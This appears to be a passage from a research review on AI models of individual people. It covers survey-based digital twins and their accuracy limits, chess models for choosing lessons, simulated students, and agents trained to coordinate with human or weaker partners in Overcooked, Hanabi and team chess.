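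Self-agreement is also not a true ceiling, because a model's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose a woman is undecided on a question and answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time. Its normalised accuracy would be 121% (70% divided by 58%).

People who remember their first answer may instead repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Park and colleagues suspect that memory had some of this effect in their study, because their participants were more consistent than expected from earlier GSS studies on 108 of 131 comparable questions.

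### Twins built from 500 answers

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews publicly. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a public alternative. It surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and included classic experiments on biased judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices.

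The researchers built the twins without the answers to the experiments and the pricing study, then had them predict those answers. The fourth round repeated the same questions to measure how consistently participants answered them. The accuracy measure gives partial credit. For a question with numbered options, it is 1 minus the distance between the predicted and actual answers divided by the range of the scale, so a prediction one step away on a seven-point scale scores 83%.

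With GPT-4.1-mini, the twins scored 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% scored by the participants' own later answers. But partial credit also raises the scores of bad predictions, and random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the participants' score. A dozen other combinations of models, formats and prompts gave similar results.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the twins with models that knew only demographics, which Toubia and colleagues had not done, and used a much harder test. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They then put the same questions to the twins, which now had all of each person's earlier answers, and compared the twins' responses with the people's on 164 outcomes.

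| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model's own answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions using hundreds of answers were only 0.002 more accurate than predictions using demographics, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation was about a third higher but still low.

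### Accuracy and correlation

Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, because correlation depends on how people compare with one another. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given all their earlier answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second correctly predicts who feels less in control. Such a model could help a campaign find the people most receptive to a policy, while doing little to predict whether any one of them will support it.

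A correlation also depends on what the researchers compare. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to one question. The personality correlations in the first table compare one person's scores on five traits with the model's predictions of those scores. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism (the averages in Twin-2K-500 are 4.0 and 2.7 out of 5), so a model can do well on this measure by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. In the first table, predictions from demographics had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was no smaller than that of predicting the average for everyone.

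The two measures differed most for the economic games. In Park and colleagues' work with GPT-4o, the average correlation within each person's set of choices was between 0.40 and 0.51, depending on the information the model was given. Across people, the correlations for the individual games were between 0.03 and 0.12. The model could predict to some extent how people generally play each game, but could barely predict who would play differently.

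### Why the results differ

Differences in the questions account for part of the gap between the encouraging GSS results and the later disappointing ones. A person's answers to some GSS questions are good evidence about their answers to others. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that a participant's remaining survey answers stated or implied 55% of the answers to be predicted. Peng and colleagues' new studies often had little to do with the original 500 questions.

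Their comparison with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, supports this explanation. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost on the same background information plus other participants' answers to the question. Even with 650 participants in the training data, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The background answers therefore seem to contain limited information about these outcomes, however well a model uses them. Without seeing anyone's answers to the new question, the twins achieved the same correlation as XGBoost trained on about 180 people.

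Better language models have helped less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results, a correlation of 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to 0. In Park and colleagues' work, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy by 4.5 points when the model was given interviews and survey answers, and by 4.2 points when it was given only demographics. The newer model predicted answers better in general, but detailed information about the person helped it barely more than it helped the older one.

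In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from answers people gave before 2023 in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and tested them on the same people's later answers. The simulations came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but were of limited use for predicting individuals. They also failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions were related.

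The cost of collecting detailed information is another obstacle. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the first session. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead uses existing survey data on matters such as employment, family and how people spend their time. Even accurate digital twins may not replace new respondents. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats this as a separate question from accuracy, which depends on whether the twins' personal information is strong and stable enough to improve estimates about people.

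### Typical failures

Twins tend to resemble one another too much. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from those of the person it represented, but by only 0.175 from those the language model gave with no personal information and 0.132 from those of a model given only the person's demographics.

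When a model has to give its best guess, its guesses unavoidably vary less than people's answers. If the guesses that minimize squared error have a correlation of r with the answers, their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the guesses would have only a fifth of the human spread. Always playing the most probable chess move causes the same problem. The lost variation gives a misleading picture of a group, though it doesn't make predictions about individuals worse.

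A more serious fault is that predictions resemble a generic answer, though detailed information about the person can reduce this. Park and colleagues found that a model given only demographics agreed with an uninformed model on 75% of GSS questions and with the person on 61%. When given interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the uninformed model on 64% and with the person on 73%. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so independent replication would be valuable.

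Stereotyping is easiest to see in politics. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics alone, and 0.38 in simulations that also used interviews and survey answers. A model told that someone is conservative predicts conservative answers too often, including on issues where that person disagrees with other conservatives.

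Twins are also too knowledgeable and too rational. Toubia and colleagues tried to reproduce an experiment in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. In another experiment, about 45% of people but only 4% of twins refused a vaccine that was less dangerous than the disease. Weakened chess engines have a similar problem.

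Language models reproduce some famous human biases, possibly because their training data describes them. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly favored the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that tested the same tendency. Reproducing the result of a well-known experiment is therefore weak evidence that a twin would make the same mistake as its human counterpart in an unfamiliar situation.

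Accuracy also varies between groups. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' simulations, detailed information narrowed the gap in accuracy between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, which is about the size of the gap in the participants' own consistency.

An ordinary survey may still describe a whole group better than a simulation does. On the 132 questions available for comparison, the public results of the 2022 GSS were closer to the participants' distribution of answers (a total variation distance of 0.071) than the best simulation was (0.106). But the survey's most common response correctly predicted an individual's answer only 56% of the time, compared with 72% for that simulation.

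### What people's writing reveals

Written text is easier to obtain than a two-hour interview, but it may contain little about the question of interest. The short self-descriptions in Park and colleagues' study improved predictions of GSS answers no more than demographics did. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether language models could predict people's personality scores from text those people had written. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the models' own default expectations. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual predictions, but only for some traits.

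The average error can hide this failure because most people are near the middle. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 3 and 4 on a five-point trait. A model that always predicts 3.5 will seldom be wrong by more than half a point, but it will miss by two points for a person who scores 1.5. Its errors are largest for people far from the middle, for whom an individual model would be most useful.

With enough text, a model can also learn how someone writes. Tang and colleagues adapted their chess method for short records to Llama 3.1, an open language model, by adding a token for each author. They trained these tokens with small adapters and judged the results by how well the model predicted each author's text. They consider the results promising, but note that this measures style only indirectly. An author's favourite subjects could also make the text easier to predict.

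### Learning from recorded choices

The methods developed for chess apply most directly to other records of actions. Omi and colleagues used player vectors to identify most Rocket League players among 2,000 candidates, where random guessing would succeed 0.05% of the time. They also altered the vectors to create new playing styles, and used the technique to edit images of celebrities. But few activities outside games provide the detailed records of each person's actions that Rocket League and chess do.

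Psychology experiments provide shorter records from far more people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. Centaur is a population model because its weights are the same for everyone, but it can use a participant's earlier choices in an experiment to predict the next one. It improved predictions for participants and experiments that were not in its training data.

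Binz and colleagues propose Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they argue that a model able to predict behaviour across so many tasks probably shares something with the mechanisms that produce it. They also point out that Centaur's internal representations became more closely aligned with human data during training, even though its only task was to predict choices.

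Critics argue that predicting people's choices is not the same as explaining them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought and could be trained just as well on any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to people. This is not an objection to Centaur's predictions, and someone who only wants to know what people will choose may not need to know why. But without a known mechanism, it is hard to judge in advance which new situations the model will handle well.

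Peng and colleagues tried Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices made by other people, as the base model for their digital twins. It was worse than GPT at predicting the particular people the twins represented. The researchers suggest that the reason may be the older Llama model Centaur is built on, the format of the questions, or Centaur's unfamiliarity with them.

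## Teaching with a model of the learner's mistakes

A chess engine can point out every mistake in a player's games, but it gives little guidance on which to work on first. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues suggested that Maia could help by separating predictable blunders from random ones, since a player who keeps making a predictable kind of mistake knows what to fix to reach the next level. Kleinberg and Anderson argued that a coach who understands how a particular person could improve would help more than one who only knows players of that strength.

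### Choosing which mistakes to teach

These proposals suggest a procedure for choosing lessons. A program compares each move in the learner's games with the engine's best move. For each mistake, the engine calculates how much the move reduced the learner's chance of winning. A personal model estimates how likely this learner is to make the mistake in such a position, and a population model for a slightly higher rating estimates how likely somewhat stronger players are to make it. The most useful lessons should concern mistakes that greatly reduce the chance of winning, are likely for this learner, and are rare among the stronger players.

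One simple way to combine the three numbers is

score = cost × (p_learner − p_stronger)

The score is the winning chance the learner would save, on average, in each such position if she made the mistake only as often as the stronger players do and played the best move the rest of the time. The table scores five mistakes by an imaginary player, using invented numbers. The queen capture comes from the invented position, and the last column shows the scores the program would calculate from her rating alone.

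| Mistake | Cost (points) | Personal model | Players at her rating | Players 200 points higher | Score | Score from rating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing with the queen | 22 | 80% | 50% | 15% | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Overlooking a deep sacrifice | 30 | 55% | 56% | 52% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Trading a knight at the wrong time | 3 | 70% | 40% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Leaving a rook undefended | 45 | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
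| Pushing a pawn in front of her king | 20 | 5% | 60% | 15% | −2.0 | 9.0 |

The queen capture is clearly the best mistake to teach. Overlooking the sacrifice hurts her position more, but players rated 200 points higher overlook it almost as often, so it is probably too hard for her yet. The knight trade is a firm habit but does little harm, and leaving the rook undefended was a slip she is unlikely to repeat. Without a personal model, the program would have chosen the pawn push, a mistake that is common at her rating but rare for her.

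The procedure assumes that weaker players should next study whatever separates them from players at a higher rating. But the models learn from different people at each rating, not from the same people as they improve. Stronger players may avoid the queen capture because they calculate better in general, in which case teaching weaker players that one pattern might not help them much.

### Why the predictions must be coherent

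The score depends on the difference between two predictions, so it is useful only if that difference reflects a real change in how people play. If predictions vary erratically from one rating to the next, as they did with the nine separate Maia networks, the program will pick mistakes that only seem to disappear at the next level.

In an ideal teaching position, the predicted move changes once, from a mistake to the best move, as the player's rating rises. Tang and colleagues call such positions *transitional*. The players who should study one are those rated just below the point where the move changes.

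About 22% of positions were transitional for Maia-2, compared with 17% for the original Maia. Most of the improvement came in positions from players rated up to 1600, where the share rose from 13% to 23%, while for players above 2000 it rose only from 20% to 22%. Maia-2 improved much more on the stricter test, which requires the correct move to become more likely at every step up in rating.

Most positions are no use for this kind of lesson, because players of very different strength would probably make the same move. Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22% of positions. Jiao and colleagues still collected more than a million suitable positions.

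Both coherence measures compare the model's predictions with one another and with the correct move. They do not test whether individual players follow the predicted path as they improve. Monroe and colleagues list modelling that path among the uses of Maia-3, along with tutoring, but their main tests measure how accurate the model's predictions are.

### What Maia's site offers learners

The Maia team runs a free public site with several tools of this kind. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes the Moves by Rating graph, which shows how likely players at each level are to choose each candidate move. A learner can see whether a mistake becomes less common at the next level or persists among strong players. The Blunder Meter shows how often players of a chosen rating would make a good, acceptable or bad move in the position. The Move Map plots each move's popularity against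 the engine's evaluation of it.

Learners can also solve puzzles, or pick openings and practise the positions that follow against Maia. After each drill, the site reviews the critical decisions and estimates the rating the learner played at. The May 2026 announcement of *Maia-3* also lists endgame drills and opponents rated from 600 to 2600.

The tools described there work from a rating, so they correspond to the last column of the table, not to a personal model. They also leave the learner to decide which mistakes deserve attention.

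### Do learners improve?

The argument for these tools is that models can predict mistakes, players will use the tools, and players who use them will improve. There is good evidence that models can predict mistakes. Like other models, Maia-2 predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones, but Tang and colleagues found that its advantage over the original Maia was larger for mistakes than for optimal moves.

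A little evidence also comes from actual play. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned people who challenged their bots on Lichess to play either Maia or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time after facing Maia-2 and 40.3% after facing Maia. This shows that Maia-2, the more coherent model, is at least as appealing an opponent. But because people also enjoy games that teach them nothing, it doesn't show whether players learn more from Maia-2.

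It is not yet known whether this kind of teaching helps players improve. Tang and colleagues left developing learning aids to later work and wrote that Maia-2 cannot replace skilled human coaches. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether players learn more from lessons chosen using a model of their mistakes than from lessons chosen by an engine alone. Comparing players who use such a tool with those who do not would be poor evidence, because keener players may be more likely to use it. *Who Benefits from AI* (2024) studies this kind of self-selection among Lichess players who ask Stockfish to analyse their games.

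The closest chess experiment concerns advice during a game. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) note that an engine's best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. They trained a model on 256 million positions to predict human moves and results, then recommended the move with the highest expected result if people of the player's rating played the rest of the game. Suppose that in the invented position, weak players win 45% of the time after blocking with the bishop, because the next few moves are hard to find, but 50% after moving the king aside. The program would recommend the king move, although the engine rates the block higher.

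In simulated games with one piece of advice at a random moment, this method beat Stockfish's advice by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3 points at 2400. To detect an effect in people, the researchers chose positions where they expected an advantage of at least 20 points. Twenty club players then played 600 games from these positions, each starting just after a typical human move, Stockfish's move or the recommended one. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the recommended move than after either of the others. At the lowest ratings, it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35 points. Among the strongest players, there was no difference between the two.

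The opponent in these games was the same model used to choose the advice, so some of the advantage may have come from exploiting mistakes the model was already known to make. The experiment also measured how well players did with advice, but not how well they could play afterwards without it. Advice that helps a learner win the current game may even be bad teaching if it steers her away from positions she needs to practise.

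In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) did test learning, though outside chess. They gave people ten minutes to work out a mystery function's rule from examples, after a misleading hint had given each person a false belief about one part of the rule. If the function works only for numbers greater than 2 but the learner believes the limit is 4, only the examples 3 and 4 can expose the mistake. A good teacher therefore has to work out what the learner believes and show examples that expose the mistake early.

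Ross and Andreas compared random examples with those chosen by GPT-4 and by ATOM, a program that explicitly infers the learner's false belief. GPT-4 and ATOM both beat random choice. ATOM identified which part of the rule a person had wrong 71% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4, but its students did not learn noticeably faster than GPT-4's. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 made up for its worse diagnoses by choosing examples that people find easier, such as small numbers. Better prediction of a learner's mistakes may therefore add little if the lesson is poorly designed.

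People can also learn from programs that are not designed to imitate them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters studied positions illustrating ideas taken from AlphaZero. The share of puzzles they solved in AlphaZero's way rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. The researchers had kept only ideas that another AI could learn, a test they acknowledge may be a poor guide to what people can learn. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Ordinary engine analysis may therefore already help, and lessons based on a model of the learner would have to do better.

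### When help replaces effort

The largest relevant chess experiment varied learners' access to help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members 12 weeks of training on a custom app, alongside their usual coaching. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, there were 216 participants, about half of them 18 or younger.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all players faced an engine set to their level. The app alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move, and gave feedback once they had moved. A randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move. Players with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%.

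INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* attributes the difference to lost effort. Players who could request help on demand did better during training but worse when tested without help. They completed 24% fewer training games, and their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Many knew they were relying on help too much. More motivated players lost less, but greater skill did not reduce the loss. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained in tests weeks later.

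The experiment does not show whether human-like models teach better than engines, because both groups had the same opponents and alerts. The button did harm when players used it on problems that were difficult but within their reach, and had little effect on trivial or very hard ones. A teaching program that uses a human-like model to select mistakes that slightly stronger players avoid is meant to find these difficult but reachable problems, so it should let the learner struggle with them before it shows the answer. Maia's site does this with puzzles, where the analysis tools open only after the learner finishes or gives up, but in its opening drills the tools are always available.

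Help on request does not always harm students. In two randomised trials with high-school physics students, *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) found that high achievers benefited more from help on request and low achievers more from personalised recommendations.

### Practising on simulated students

Trials with real learners are slow and expensive, so researchers also build simulated students, usually by telling a language model to act as a learner with certain gaps in knowledge. Trainee teachers can practise on them, and developers can use them to test questions and lessons.

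To be useful for teaching, a simulated student needs to make mistakes for the same reasons as a real one, not just give the same wrong answers. For example, some children carry over a rule from adding fractions when they multiply. They keep the common denominator and multiply only the numerators, so 1/5 × 2/5 becomes 2/5. A simulated student might give that answer because it follows the same rule, or because it has worked out the correct answer, 2/25, and altered it to look like a beginner's. A teacher can't tell which from one wrong answer, but the difference may show when the teacher asks for an explanation, sets a similar problem or corrects the mistake. A simulation that can already use the right method may appear to learn it far too easily.

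A model trained to be broadly capable has to behave like someone who is not, and it cannot simply unlearn what it knows. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *competence paradox* and sets three requirements for a simulated student. The student must apply a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes and explanations must follow from the knowledge it is supposed to have, and stay stable across similar problems and over a long conversation. Where the misconception is not relevant, it must perform at the student's level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

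*Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) examined what happens when these requirements are not met. It analysed 3,339 statements by simulated primary-school pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers, looking for knowledge or reasoning that the pupils were not supposed to have. The paper calls this *competence leakage*, which can spoil a simulation even when the pupil's statement is factually correct.

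Yuan and colleagues also distinguish simulating performance from simulating learning. A simulation of performance reproduces what a student gets right and wrong at one moment, which is enough to estimate a question's difficulty. Testing a teaching method requires a simulation that also changes as a real student would, including by forgetting. Maia-2 simulates only performance, since nothing in it represents the effect of a lesson. Jiao and colleagues add that Maia-2's novice-like mistakes do not show that it has a novice's knowledge, because it retains much of its chess knowledge when set to a low rating.

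Training on real students' records can make simulated mistakes more like a particular student's. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one student's records and tests it on unseen records from the same student. But those records cannot show what the student would have done after different guidance. To check that, the paper proposes controlled studies in which real students receive the same guidance as their simulators.

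## Working with a weaker partner

A teaching program predicts a learner's mistakes so it can correct them. A program that shares a task with someone can use the same predictions to adjust its own actions, so that its partner faces situations they can handle.

### Why training with copies fails

Many game-playing agents, including Leela, learn by *self-play* against copies of themselves. They never play a human in training and still beat people, because an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that when both players share the reward, a partner's unexpected mistake can hurt the agent too.

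In one example, an agent can choose an option that gives both players a reward of 8 if the partner replies correctly and 1 if not. An agent trained with copies of itself chooses this option because the copies always reply correctly. Suppose the alternative gives a reward of 5 whatever the partner does. The risky option is then better on average only if the partner replies correctly more than 57% of the time (8p + 1 − p > 5, where p is the probability of a correct reply). Training with copies gives the agent no reason to learn whether a person will reply correctly that often.

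Copies trained together also develop private conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would guess. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much scores drop with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24.5 points out of 25 with themselves, 15.6 with agents from other runs of the same training, and 4.0 with a bot that follows human players' conventions.

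### A cloned human in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same reward. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and used half of them to train a model to imitate people, a method called behavioural cloning. They then trained a separate agent by trial and error to work well with that model.

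Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the upper pot and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it while the person filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept to one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

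The human model was crude, and sometimes repeated one action until a hand-written rule made it move at random. Carroll and colleagues therefore considered whether their agent had benefited because an erratic partner exposed it to more varied situations, not because the partner resembled a person. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Varied partners without human data

Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) obtained better results just by varying the agent's training partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each one at the start, middle and end of training. A final agent then learns to work with all 96 versions. Separate runs produce different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled partners.

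In a test with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained on a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Without the unskilled versions, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. But the agent trained on a human model may have been a weak comparison, because that model had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen.

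Varied partners are also limited because they all pursue the official reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook only with tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless.

### Where the dispute stands

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tested both approaches with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. In the second, players could also choose between onion and tomato soup. The researchers added their own method, which learns a short vector describing how each partner plays, much like a player vector in chess. Sampling new vectors produces new training partners.

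| Training partners | Score, first kitchen | Score, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 34 |
| Artificial partners with a bonus for variety | 76 | 64 |
| Cloned human model | 54 | 85 |
| Generated partners, artificial data only | 81 | 88 |
| Generated partners, artificial and human data | 91 | 93 |

The cloned human model now beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens but lost to the better artificial partners in the first. Combining the two kinds of data gave the highest scores, although the lead over the cloned model in the second kitchen was not statistically significant.

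Later work has weakened the case for Overcooked as a test. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traced most failures with new partners to situations the agents had not met in training, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. However, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with an unusually varied set of partners coordinated worse with new ones.

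The strongest recent result without human data comes from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026). Their agent trained with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. In tests with 73 people, it outscored five other methods in two kitchens it had never seen, although four of those methods had trained in them. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained artificial partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add more, but with a poorly trained one, it used the onion to complete a soup in the other pot. None of the five other methods had learned from human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would have helped.

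An AI can also get information about people from written rules. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Hanabi-playing programs and tested them with the bot that follows human conventions. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 points with this bot, and 20.3 when the researchers gave the model a description of the conventions. The bot averages 21.1 with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained networks by self-play and rewarded them for agreeing with such a program, which raised the score to about 22.

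These networks also did best with a second set of bots, which Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 human games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The networks scored up to 21.8, compared with 19.7 for the best earlier method that Chirra and colleagues tested, but no people took part in these tests.

So agents can become good partners in simple kitchens without any human data. Information about people seems to matter more when they have preferences or conventions that cannot be inferred from the reward. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. The assistant plans using a network that predicts the person's actions, and it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed.

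### Two forms of team chess

In Overcooked, the partners act at the same time. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies partners who take over from each other. Each side in its chess games has a strong senior and a weak junior. The junior is the Maia network for players rated in the 1100s, and the standard senior is a version of Leela rated about 3050.

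In the first game, *stochastic tag team*, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and they cannot consult. The senior has to leave positions that the junior can play. In the second, *hand and brain*, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses a move with a piece of that type. People play this game too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better.

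Hamade and colleagues designed three seniors to replace Leela:

- The *tree* agent is Maia with a tree search. It explores the continuations that Maia's own probabilities favour and uses Maia's estimates of who is winning, with no help from a strong engine.
- The *expector* looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and averages over who might make them and what the juniors would probably play. Leela evaluates the resulting positions.
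- The *attuned* agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

### Choosing a move the partner can follow

In tag team, the expector chooses the move

m* = argmax_m ¼ Σ_s E[w | m, s], where s ∈ {00, 01, 10, 11}

Here w is the team's chance of winning after two further moves. The first digit of s shows which opponent replies, and the second shows which member of the expector's team then moves, with 0 for the junior and 1 for the senior. The four combinations are equally likely.

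A simplified, invented position has two candidate moves, and the opponents have only one legal reply to each, so only the second coin flip matters.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chance with the right follow-up | 70% | 65% |
| Chance that the junior finds it | 20% | 90% |
| Winning chance if the junior misses it | 40% | 55% |
| Average if the junior moves next | 46% | 64% |
| Average over both results of the coin flip | 58% | 64.5% |

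An ordinary engine plays A, which is 5 points better with perfect play, but the expector plays B because the junior can usually follow it up.

In hand and brain, the expector names the piece type p with the highest value of Σ_m D_p(m)·w(m), where D_p(m) is the probability that the junior chooses move m when it has to move a piece of that type, and w(m) is the value of that move. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move worth 70%, but the junior would find it only a quarter of the time and otherwise play a knight move worth 30%. Naming the knight is then worth 40%. If the junior is equally likely to play either of two rook moves, worth 60% and 55%, naming the rook is worth 57.5%.

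### Weaker at chess, better in a team

Each new senior played thousands of games with Maia as its junior against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. In the table, a draw counts as half a win, so a score above 50% means the new senior was a better teammate than Leela.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
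| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% (one version for each game) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The tree agent loses almost every ordinary game against Leela, but it beats Leela's team in both forms of team chess. Maia itself was a terrible senior (last row), so a weak senior does not always suit a weak junior.

In the expector's tag-team games, its own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its junior's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior. The expector's own moves were thus 0.21 points worse than Leela's, while its junior's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's junior.

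### Helping and tricking

The gap between the two juniors could arise because the expector's junior played better or Leela's junior played worse. Hamade and colleagues call these effects *helping* and *tricking*. A senior helps its own junior if that junior's next move loses less than usual, and tricks the opposing junior if that junior's next move loses more.

The two teams reach different kinds of positions, so a direct comparison would be unfair. The researchers instead compared the moves juniors made after a senior's move with the moves they made after a move by that senior's own junior. The table gives the difference in points of winning chance, first for the new senior and then for Leela in the same games.

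| Effect | Tree / Leela | Expector / Leela | Attuned / Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 / −0.03 | 1.38 / −0.27 | 0.25 / −0.01 |
| Helping, when the opposing junior moves in between | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.34 |
| Helping, when the opposing senior moves in between | 0.46 / 0.15 | 1.88 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.20 |

The appendix prints the same subtraction for both effects, which would make helping negative, so the positive figures presumably reverse the order.

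All three designs tricked the opposing junior, but the attuned agent helped its own junior no more than Leela did. The expector helped its junior much less when the opposing junior was to move next, probably because it then chose to set a trap instead. The tree and attuned agents also seem to have steered the game towards positions that suited their side, since their juniors lost 0.56 and 0.37 points less per move than Leela's junior even when no senior had made either of the last two moves. The expector, which looks only two moves ahead, had no such effect.

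To separate the effects, the researchers built two expectors. One considered only the opponents' next move, so it could only trick the weak opponent, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it could only help its partner, and it scored 57%. Much of the 66.5% therefore comes from exploiting a weak opponent, which is a different skill from supporting a weak partner and has less benign uses.

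In hand and brain, the tree agent was the best senior, but its junior lost slightly more per move than it would have by choosing freely (3.55 points instead of 3.29). The team won partly because its moves were harder to answer. When the tree agent made its junior switch to the agent's chosen move, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

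### When the partner model is wrong

In these tests, the seniors had learned from or consulted the network they played with. Hamade and colleagues then replaced the juniors on both teams with the Maia networks for players rated in the 1100s and 1900s.

| Senior and game | Built for 1900s, playing with 1900s | Built for 1100s, playing with 1900s | Built for 1900s, playing with 1100s |
|---|---|---|---|
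| Tree, tag team | 50.0% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Expector, tag team | 65.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Attuned, tag team | 53.0% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
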